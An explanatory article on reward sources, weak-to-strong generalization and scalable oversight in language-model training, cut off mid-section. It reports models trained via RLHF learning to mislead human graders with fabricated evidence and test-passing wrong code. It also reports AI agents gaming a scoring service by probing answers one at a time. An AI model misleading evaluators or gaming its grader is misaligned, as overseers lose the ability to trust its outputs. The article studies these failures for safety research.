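# Why external reward sources limit what a model can learn, and whether co-evolving rewards can lift the limit

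## What is a reward source, and what would it mean for one to set a ceiling?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it write responses, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents and, usually, to imitate example answers. The model can therefore already write, and reinforcement learning changes what it tends to write. Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The *reward source* is whatever supplies the scores. It may be people, a second model, a set of tests, or a quantity computed from the policy itself.

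Because the policy learns from its scores, a weakness in the reward source may limit what the policy can learn. Researchers give two reasons to expect this. First, people, and models trained to imitate their judgements, cannot reliably grade work beyond their own ability. Second, a standard fixed before training may stop measuring quality once training has changed what the policy writes. Some researchers therefore let the reward source change while the policy trains. Whether that lifts the limit or only moves it depends partly on how training uses the scores to update the policy.

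### One step of training

Suppose the prompt is a mathematics problem. The policy writes four responses, and the reward source gives 1 to the response that reaches the right answer and 0 to the other three. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, converts each score $r_i$ into an *advantage*, which measures how much better a response did than the others in its group of $G$:

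$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make the correct response more probable and the wrong ones less probable. It scales each response's contribution by its advantage and limits how much a single update can change the policy.

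This calculation depends only on differences within the group. Scores of 10, 9, 9 and 9 give exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. Four equal scores give four zeros, whether the responses were all excellent or all bad, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If the scores are 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90, dividing by their standard deviation still gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58, so a hundredth of a point of noise in the scoring drives as strong an update as a clear difference in quality. Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator, but this helps only when the spread is about as small as the constant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that drops the division, because dividing gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the responses score alike.

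Left alone, the optimiser would carry the policy wherever the scores lead, so developers usually charge it for moving. They measure the movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy $\pi$ and the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

If the starting model is evenly split between two possible answers to a question, and the trained policy gives the first answer 80% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It is zero when the two distributions match. Researchers often call it "KL distance", but the term is loose because swapping the two distributions gives a different number (0.22 here). Training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting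 point.

That objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives, and it shows what a policy can get out of a reward source. For two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.5, one extra point of reward for $a$ multiplies its odds over $b$ by $e^2$, about 7.4. But if $a$ is better than $b$ and the source scores them alike, training leaves their odds as they were in the starting model. A *ceiling* can therefore be defined fairly exactly as the level of quality above which the source stops giving better responses higher scores. If the source's mistakes are biased in one direction, the result is worse than a ceiling, because training shifts the odds towards responses it scores too highly.

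The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real network shares its weights across prompts, so what it learns from one question can carry over to questions that the source scores badly or doesn't score at all. This gives a policy at least one possible way to surpass its source. The starting model also limits the policy, whatever the reward, because a response with zero probability at the start stays at zero. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) add in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that sampling only a finite number of responses can narrow the policy's range further.

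### From human labels to the policy's own signals

Yang and colleagues sort reward sources into five levels, L0 to L4, by how much people must keep supplying after training starts.

At L0 a person supplies an answer, a preference or a judgement for every training instance. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong language model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, and machine labels are the reverse.

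In L1, developers reuse human judgement instead of paying for new judgements. One way is to train a *reward model*, a network that learns from pairs of responses to give the higher score to the one people preferred. Developers then usually freeze it and use it to score responses that no person reads. Another way is to use a *judge model*, a language model that grades responses in words or numbers, often against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Lambert reprints a ten-item rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its criteria include that the response names exactly five artefacts and that each comes from a different culture and period.

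Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, set out the arithmetic. Each criterion $d_k$ in a rubric $R$ carries a weight $w_k$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score of a response $a$ is the sum of the weights it meets, divided by the highest total it could have earned:

$$S(a,R) = \frac{\sum_k \mathbb{1}[a \text{ meets } d_k]\; w_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

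With weights of 5, 3, 2 and −4, a response that meets the first two criteria scores 8/10. If it also commits the fault, it scores 4/10.

A *checkable reward* comes from a mechanical procedure, such as matching an answer, running a program against tests, or passing a formal proof to a proof checker. Its place on the ladder depends on who has to write the check. Yang and colleagues put answer keys and test suites at L0 when someone must write them for each new problem, even though the scoring is automatic. Proof checkers and the rules of a game belong at L2, where reward no longer depends mainly on human evaluation, because they can score any number of new attempts.

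Signals from the policy itself also sit at L2. The reward may be the policy's confidence in its response. It may also be agreement, in which case the policy answers one question many times and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. Neither needs a label, but both can only reinforce what the policy already favours. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), proved that, as long as the majority answer stays the same, training on majority votes drives the policy to put all its probability on the answer it favoured at the start, right or wrong. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases training only strengthened the model's initial preference. In the other three it changed whether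 the model's top answer was correct, and one of the changes they show was from right to wrong.

The top two levels cover tasks as well as scores. At L3 the training system generates or selects its own problems and environments. At L4 rewards, tasks and policy all adapt together, while people only set aims and safety constraints and provide independent oversight. The levels describe who does the work during training, not how trustworthy the scores are. A single training pipeline can span more than one level. For example, ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback collects human preferences at L0 and turns them into a reward model at L1.

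### The competence argument and the drift argument

The competence argument has three premises.

1. Training favours a better response over a worse one only if the reward source gives the better one a higher score.
2. A judge does that reliably only if the judge can tell which response is better.
3. When the work is beyond the judge's own ability, the judge often cannot tell.

It follows that training against such a judge stops improving the work somewhere near the limit of the judge's ability. The first premise is close to a restatement of the odds formula, with the same exception for lessons that carry over between prompts. The argument depends most on the third premise, which is also the easiest to doubt, because checking work is often easier than doing it. Someone who could never have found a proof may still be able to follow it line by line. So the ceiling, if there is one, is the best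 work the judge can recognise, which may be well above what it can produce.

David Silver and Richard Sutton make a strong version of the argument in their 2025 essay, covered in the reading notes *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They criticize "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges an agent's action before seeing its outcome. Relying on this, they write, usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. Their claim does not cover all human feedback, since an expert who waits to see how an action turns out has more information to judge it by.

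The drift argument starts from different premises.

1. The makers of a fixed reward source build it around the responses they have, or can foresee, at the time.
2. Training changes the responses.
3. How well a standard ranks responses, and whether it separates them at all, depends on what those responses are like.

A standard that worked at the start can fail later in two ways. It may become unreliable, giving high scores to poor work of a kind its makers never saw. Further training then raises the score while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. Or it may become uninformative, a failure that Ding and colleagues describe at both ends of training. Early on, a rubric can be so strict that every response scores low. Later, more and more responses satisfy every criterion, and the scores bunch together at the top. Under GRPO, both cases produce advantages that are either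 zero or noise. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, makes the general point more cautiously, saying that fixed evaluation "may become less informative" as an agent's capabilities change.

Neither argument depends on the other. Suppose an excellent physician writes a rubric for answers to medical questions, and one criterion asks whether the answer says when to seek urgent care. At first only careful answers do, so the criterion identifies them. After some training every answer does, and the rubric no longer separates good answers from bad ones, although the physician still could. The rubric fails because of drift, even though the physician is competent. Now suppose that a panel of general practitioners grades each week's new answers afresh, but the questions concern a rare disease on which the policy has become more accurate than the panel. The panel's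 standard is up to date, but its members don't know enough about the disease to tell which answer is right.

Updating a reward source on the policy's latest responses directly addresses drift. It addresses the limit set by the judge's competence only if it also makes the judge better at telling good responses from bad ones, and new responses alone do not provide information about which ones are good.

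*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, January 2024) opens with two worries, that reward models trained on human preferences may be "bottlenecked by human performance level" and that a separate frozen reward model cannot improve while the policy trains. Both are premises of the paper, not findings. Yuan and colleagues proposed having the model grade its own responses, so that its grading would improve along with its writing. They believed this could "increase the ceiling" on self-improvement, but expected the effect to saturate in practice.

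### Two meanings of "external"

A reward source is *external* here if it is neither computed from the policy nor updated along with it. A frozen reward model and a fixed rubric are both external. A reward model that developers retrain on the policy's new responses is not external, even though it is a separate network.

Several papers from 2026 define "external" differently. He et al. divide rewards that need no human labels into "intrinsic" ones, such as confidence and majority votes, and "external" ones, which come from unlabelled text or from compilers, proof checkers and simulators. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same division. In *JURY-RL* (2026), by contrast, an "external judge" is a separate, powerful language model that scores the policy's outputs.

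The clash can make two compatible claims seem contradictory. He et al. write that external rewards "escape this ceiling", meaning the limit that a model's existing knowledge sets on intrinsic rewards. They reason that a compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves. This is a serious reply to the drift argument where a compiler or proof checker can do the scoring. It does not apply to a frozen reward model or a fixed rubric, which are also external in the sense used here but depend on the responses their makers had in mind.

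## Can people judge work that is beyond their own ability?

The first two premises of the competence argument need only small corrections. A model can apply what it learns on one prompt to others, which is the hope behind training strong models on weak labels, and a judge with an answer key can correctly score work that they couldn't assess without it. Most of the dispute is about the third premise, that judges often cannot tell good work from bad when it is beyond their own ability.

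### When judging is easier than doing

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or so. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives another example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but a layperson can quickly see whether it works. Developers can also make judging easier by writing tests in advance. Reading a stranger's code for mistakes is slow, but a thorough set of tests can check each new program in seconds.

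Checking work is not always faster than doing it. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. In Wei's most extreme case, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a sentence, but researchers would need years to test it on a general population. If a training run needs a score today, the score has to be based on somebody's guess about the diet.

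A long proof falls somewhere in between. Following it takes less invention than finding it, but one mistake can ruin it, so the reader must check every step to be sure of catching the mistake. If one step is flawed, a reader who can check only a random tenth of the steps has a one in ten chance of reaching it. Yet if somebody points to that step, the reader may see the problem at once. Most proposals for helping human judges rely on this difference between finding a flaw and confirming one.

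AI safety researchers have argued about this for years, because many of them hope to have AI systems do research that people then check. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect catastrophe published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people cannot inspect a powerful AI's output and determine whether the consequences will be good. Such an AI considers options that people do not, he wrote, and its outputs act through a world that nobody fully understands. If people could fully understand an AI's plan before it acted, he argued, the AI would have to be "much weaker than humans in that domain".

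Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that in practical research and development, checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He stated most of the disagreements on that list without argument, and for this one he offered only an appeal to experience.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, gave more reasons to think people can judge work they could not do themselves. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Leike's best evidence comes from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, where a paper typically takes over a thousand hours to write and perhaps twelve hours in total to review. When two committees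 assessed the same papers in an experiment, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Leike also gave exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements mostly cannot tell whether a product works, or even whether it contains what the label lists, and the market is often full of poor products. Work made to deceive a judge may also be far harder to assess than honest work.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth treats the supplement market as closer to the rule than the exception. Wentworth expects that close research into almost any household object would reveal faults that its owner never noticed but would have paid to avoid. For example, a badly placed screen can make someone's neck sore hours later, and the person may never connect the two. Sellers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't know to look for, and Wentworth expects the same problem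 when people delegate research to AI.

Several readers objected that Wentworth had answered a different claim, because checking work can be hard and still be easier than doing it. Someone buying a chair may overlook its faults but still find it much easier to judge a chair than to make one. Wentworth replied that, for AI risk, one property that is both essential and hard to check is enough to cause trouble.

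Whether there is a ceiling depends more on the readers' distinction than on who won the exchange. If judging is only easier than doing, the ceiling is higher but remains, because the policy's work can eventually become too hard for the judge to follow. The ceiling would disappear only if judging stayed easy however good the work became.

Optimists also reply that a judge can reject unclear work and ask for a clearer version. This protects the judge from being fooled, at least by work that looks obscure. But a training reward based on this rule scores excellent work the same as nonsense if the judge can't follow it. The policy learns to produce work that the judge can check, which is valuable, but the judge's ability still limits what the policy can learn.

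How much better people are at judging work than doing it also depends on the subject. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more hopeful about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods than about "conceptual" research, where they have neither. Carlsmith suggests automating the more easily checked research first and using its results to help with conceptual research.

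### Random errors and shared errors

A judge who is sometimes wrong doesn't necessarily limit the policy. It depends on whether the mistakes are random or whether judges share them.

Suppose that eleven judges each decide whether an answer is correct, that each is right 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, which has probability

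$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{11-k} \approx 0.92$$

With more judges the figure approaches 100%.

Now suppose that one answer in five contains a mistake that fools everybody, and that each judge is independently right on 87.5% of the rest. A single judge is still right on 70% of answers overall, because 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. A majority vote of eleven judges is right on nearly all of the ordinary answers but none of the deceptive ones, which comes to just under 80% overall, and even a thousand judges could not exceed 80%.

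Agreement between judges does not reveal a shared blind spot, and can hide it. Two of the independent judges agree on 58% of answers (0.7² + 0.3²). Two judges with the shared blind spot agree on about 83%, because they always agree on the answers that fool them both. The NeurIPS figure therefore shows that reviewers respond to something real in the papers, but not whether that something is quality. Leike claimed only that getting a paper accepted is harder than judging whether it should be accepted.

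Random mistakes by the judge mostly slow training down. If a judge who is right 70% of the time gives 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong", a correct response earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3. The gap is 0.4, compared with 1 for a perfect judge, but it still favours the correct response. In the odds formula from the previous section, with $\beta$ at 0.5, the odds of the correct response grow by a factor of $e^{0.8}$, about 2.2, instead of 7.4. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.2 restores the factor of 7.4, although training then takes more samples to average out the noise. Random error limits what the policy can learn only on work where the judge is reduced to guessing, because the average gap there is zero.

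When judges share a mistake, the gap in reward between correct and wrong responses reverses. On the deceptive fifth of answers, the wrong response earns 1 and the correct one 0, so training makes the wrong response more likely, and more labels only reinforce the error. A reward model trained on the judges' labels tends to average out their random mistakes and learn their shared ones. Yudkowsky made the same point in *AGI Ruin*, describing the errors of human raters as "regular, compactly describable, predictable". The competence argument is therefore strongest for tasks whose difficulty misleads most people in the same way.

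Human judgement may be unreliable for a good deal of research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) define "fuzzy" tasks as those that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that alignment research contains many such tasks, and that AI agents working on them could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments even if no agent intended to deceive. This is an argument about what could happen, and the size of the effect is an open question.

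### An experiment with misled graders

The best-known test of whether training exploits human mistakes is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, September 2024). The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two tasks where they could check whether the model was right. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs for algorithmic problems, which came with an average of 34 tests each.

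They rewarded the policy using proxies for human judgement instead of actual correctness. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of the same task and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, they rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that human graders mostly write a couple of simple tests. This reward correlated with the graders' verdicts (0.59) about as strongly as the graders' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

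Wen and colleagues then asked people to grade outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the grading a great deal:

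| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Graders' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

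In the first row, the graders ended up doing worse than a coin toss at choosing between two answers. Carelessness alone can't explain this, since a grader who guesses is right half the time, so the mistakes must have been biased in one direction. The effect was also widespread, with error rates rising for between 71% and 90% of graders, depending on the setup. The students even spent slightly longer on the later programs, which had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Wrong programs could also pass every test a student wrote. On the questions, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

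Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness then improved, and wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from the reward source.

Later work has weakened this conclusion considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the passages to under 500 tokens. They estimated that 86–88% of the cut passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. A policy trained under these conditions can rarely learn to answer correctly, so it can improve only by sounding more persuasive.

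When they reran the experiment for the general reward model, with full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human grading.

Wen and colleagues defended their design in a response printed with an earlier version of the critique. They wrote that many companies truncate long inputs during training, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long article.

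The measurements of human graders are still valid, and people who had the passage did approve more wrong answers after the policy was trained. But the question-answering half of the study provides little evidence on whether human ability limits what a model can learn, because the reward models there lacked the text rather than the skill to understand it. It mostly illustrates the first premise, that a policy doesn't learn what its reward cannot detect.

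The programming half is stronger evidence, because the reward and the students both relied on a few easy tests and so were weak in the same way. But training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Even so, the critics wrote in the earlier version of their critique that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect on programs. They also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and point out that this has already happened in deployed products trained on user feedback.

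The graders in this experiment had only minutes to judge the work, and Wen and colleagues did not vary the graders' skill. The models had about seven billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. The experiment can therefore show that training sometimes teaches models to exploit the blind spots of hurried graders, but not how much a model could learn from an expert with a week to judge its work.

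### Helping the judge

If human judges limit what a model can learn, one response is to help them judge better. Researchers have tried using AI to critique the work, debate it, and break it into smaller pieces.

A critique is a written list of faults for the judge to confirm or dismiss. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to criticise summaries of texts. Leike reports that people who read its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, which is important because most studies of assisted judging, as Wen and colleagues observe, don't test it on errors designed so that people would miss them. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic of computer code, partly on programs with mistakes that people had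 inserted. On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also invented problems, but people working with it invented fewer than the critic did alone.

This method assumes that the judge can recognise a flaw once someone has pointed it out, and that the critic mentions the flaws it can detect. Researchers can partly test the second assumption by comparing how well a model identifies flawed responses with how well it explains their flaws. Leike reported that the gap was surprisingly small in 2022 models, but that it did not shrink as models grew. A critic trained to please human evaluators may also miss the flaws they miss, in which case the judge learns nothing from the critic's failure to mention a flaw.

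In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions from the same collection of passages that Wen and colleagues used. Only the debaters could read the passage, but software marked for the judges which quotations appeared in it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved the judges' accuracy.

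Wen and colleagues found nearly the opposite of Khan's study, although they trained their task-specific reward model on its human judgements. Wen's persuasive model had no opponent and misled people, while Khan's persuasive models had to answer each other and informed them. The verified quotations in Khan's study probably helped too, and Chandna and colleagues stress that Wen's reward model had no such aids. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) is a smaller comparison that isolates the effect of an opponent more cleanly. People did the arguing, and judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

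Debate assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, and that the judge can follow the argument that exposes it. In both of these studies, the judges could have understood the passage but didn't have it, and a single accurate quotation could settle many of the questions. But an accurate quotation may not help a judge who knows too little physics to follow either side of a debate about it. If both debaters share a mistaken belief, neither will challenge it.

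Decomposition splits a large judgement into small ones. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen et al., 2024) used a language model to divide faulty programs into pieces that each did one job, and used records of earlier human repairs to choose divisions that people could work with. Over 177 hours of trials, non-experts with this help repaired a third more programs, worked 3.3 times as fast, and matched unaided experts. The trials measured repair rather than grading, though a person who can repair a program has presumably understood what was wrong with it. The method assumes that a judge who is satisfied with every piece can be satisfied with the whole. This is reasonable for a program that divides cleanly, but less reasonable for a strategy or a theory, where every step may look sensible and the mistake lies in the choice of steps.

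All of these experiments used tasks that a capable person could do with enough time and the right documents. They show that help can recover much of what judges lose to haste or missing information. It is much less certain that help can make up for missing ability, because testing this requires tasks that the judges could not do even with unlimited time but whose answers someone else knows.

If the AI critic or debater that helps a human judge is a copy of the policy, or a model that developers update along with it, then the assisted judge is a reward source that improves as the policy does, even though the person stays the same. In the same list that defended human checking, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that there is probably no reward function that people would be happy for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to optimise as hard as possible. He was most optimistic about using reinforcement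 learning only with a reward "that gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained".

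## Can a model learn more than its supervisor knows?

A student model trained on a teacher's labels often becomes more accurate than the teacher, even though training rewards it for agreeing with the teacher's mistakes. This happens because the labels only have to indicate which of the student's existing concepts the task is about, so the student can use knowledge that the labels don't contain.

Suppose a weak teacher marks 1,000 statements as true or false. It gets 600 right, and its mistakes follow no pattern. The student is a larger model trained on a vast amount of text, and it already represents whether most of these statements are true. It also represents thousands of irrelevant features, such as a statement's length. Truth predicts 600 of the labels and length only about 500, so training pushes the student to label statements by their truth. If training stops before the student memorises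 individual labels, the student will answer correctly wherever its own knowledge is good, including on many of the 400 statements that the teacher got wrong.

Now suppose that the teacher marked every long statement as true and every short one as false, and was right 600 times by luck. Length then predicts all 1,000 labels, and the student learns to label statements by length. As with human judges, the pattern of the mistakes matters as well as their number.

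This matters for reinforcement learning because a reward model also learns from a supervisor. If it can become a better judge than the people who labelled its training data, their ability does not set the limit on what a model trained with it can learn.

### Letting small models stand in for people

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI by using small models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then trained one copy of a large model on those labels and, for comparison, another copy on correct labels.

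They measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, writes as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that imitates its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse than its teacher has a negative one.

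The "ceiling" in performance gap recovered (PGR) is the large model's performance when trained on correct labels, so a student with a PGR of 1 may still not have mastered the task. Researchers also need the correct answers to calculate PGR, and they would lack those answers on the tasks that worry them most.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. On 22 text-classification datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often over half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers but sometimes over 40% from teachers closer to their own size.

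The third task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred, with the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. This result bears most directly on reward sources, and Burns and colleagues concluded from it that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They measured only the reward models' accuracy and did not train a policy with them.

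Simple changes to training helped on some tasks. One was to add a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the text datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt smaller students. Another was to train a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before. This helped on chess puzzles but not on reward modelling.

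### When the student copies the teacher's mistakes

On a yes-or-no question, whenever the student and teacher disagree, exactly one of them is right. A student that scores 75% under a teacher that scores 60% must therefore disagree with it on at least 15% of questions. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a more general version. If $d$ measures the difference between two models' predictions as a KL divergence, $F^*$ is the truth, $F_w$ the weak teacher and $F_{sw}$ the student, then

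$$d(F^*, F_{sw}) \;\ge\; d(F^*, F_w) - C\sqrt{d(F_w, F_{sw})}$$

for some constant $C$. The left side is the student's error, and the student can reduce it far below the teacher's only by disagreeing with the teacher. But training on the teacher's labels works by minimising that disagreement. With unlimited data and enough training, the student would match its teacher exactly and the PGR would be zero.

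Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. When the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the text datasets, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end, although finding the peak requires correct labels. Larger students also copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to memorise them.

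Theorists disagree about what stops a student from copying everything from its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations into three: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily or in a different way (*regularisation*), or its training stops early. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) works out when regularisation helps in a simple linear model. A student with a suitable penalty can smooth away some of the noise that the teacher fitted in its own data because its penalty was too light. But if the teacher's penalty was already heavy enough, a student with the same kind of penalty cannot do better than the teacher.

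Human supervisors may be harder to surpass than small models. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will have learned a lot about how people think, so "what a person would say" may be an easy concept for them to pick up. In the example of the 1,000 statements, that concept would predict every label, including the mistaken ones, while truth would predict only the correct ones. Burns and colleagues' experiment may also have been too easy because the pretraining text contained many examples of people doing these tasks well, whereas nobody has written examples of superhuman work.

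Later reward models have done better, within limits. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found that strong models trained on weak labels often matched or approached those trained on correct labels when tested on the dataset they learned from, but were fragile on other, similar preference datasets. A reward model has to score whatever the policy writes, so this fragility matters more for one than for a classifier that sees only familiar examples.

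### A search by AI agents

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways for a model to learn from a weak teacher. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion. The main task was again to judge which of two chatbot responses was better. The training examples came from two public preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test also included examples from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

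Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, running experiments and sharing results, for a total of about $18,000. Their best method reached 0.97.

Many of the agents' methods relied heavily on the student's existing knowledge and treated the teacher's labels as rough evidence. One method, which reached 0.78, first prompts the untrained student to judge which response is better, using several wordings and both orders. It then estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and combines the student's judgments with the teacher's labels using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher's label favors B, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples. The odds for A fall from 4 to 4 × 0.4/0.6, about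 2.7, a probability of 73%. The method therefore trains the student to lean towards A, despite the teacher's label. It then repeats the process twice, using the partly trained student's predictions.

The researchers next tried two of the agents' methods on judging solutions to maths and coding problems, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that this method depended on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code.

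They also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between the responses were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that their way of asking for those preferences was too crude, because the model could answer only with a single word and no reasoning.

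The 0.97 doesn't show that weak labels are enough on their own. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scoring service that calculated PGR from the correct labels. Even when the student never saw a correct label, the agents used these scores to decide which methods to keep. Some agents also worked out the right answers by changing their answer to one test question at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic reports that the team disqualified the entries in which it detected cheating. The transfer to maths is better evidence, because the agents had not developed the method on that data. A task that nobody can grade would have no scoring service to guide such a search.

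### Training without a teacher

If the student model supplies most of the knowledge, it may not need a teacher. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in which a pretrained model labels a dataset itself. The method searches for a set of labels that are consistent with one another, then trains the model on them.

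Fitting together has two parts. The first is *mutual predictability*, which measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. For each example $x_i$, the method shows the model the rest of the labelled dataset $D$ and records the probability it gives to the label $y_i$. It then adds up the logarithms:

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

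The total is high when a single concept the model already has explains all the labels. Suppose the dataset contains the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. If the first claim is labeled "true" in the model's input, the model will assign a high probability to "true" for the second.

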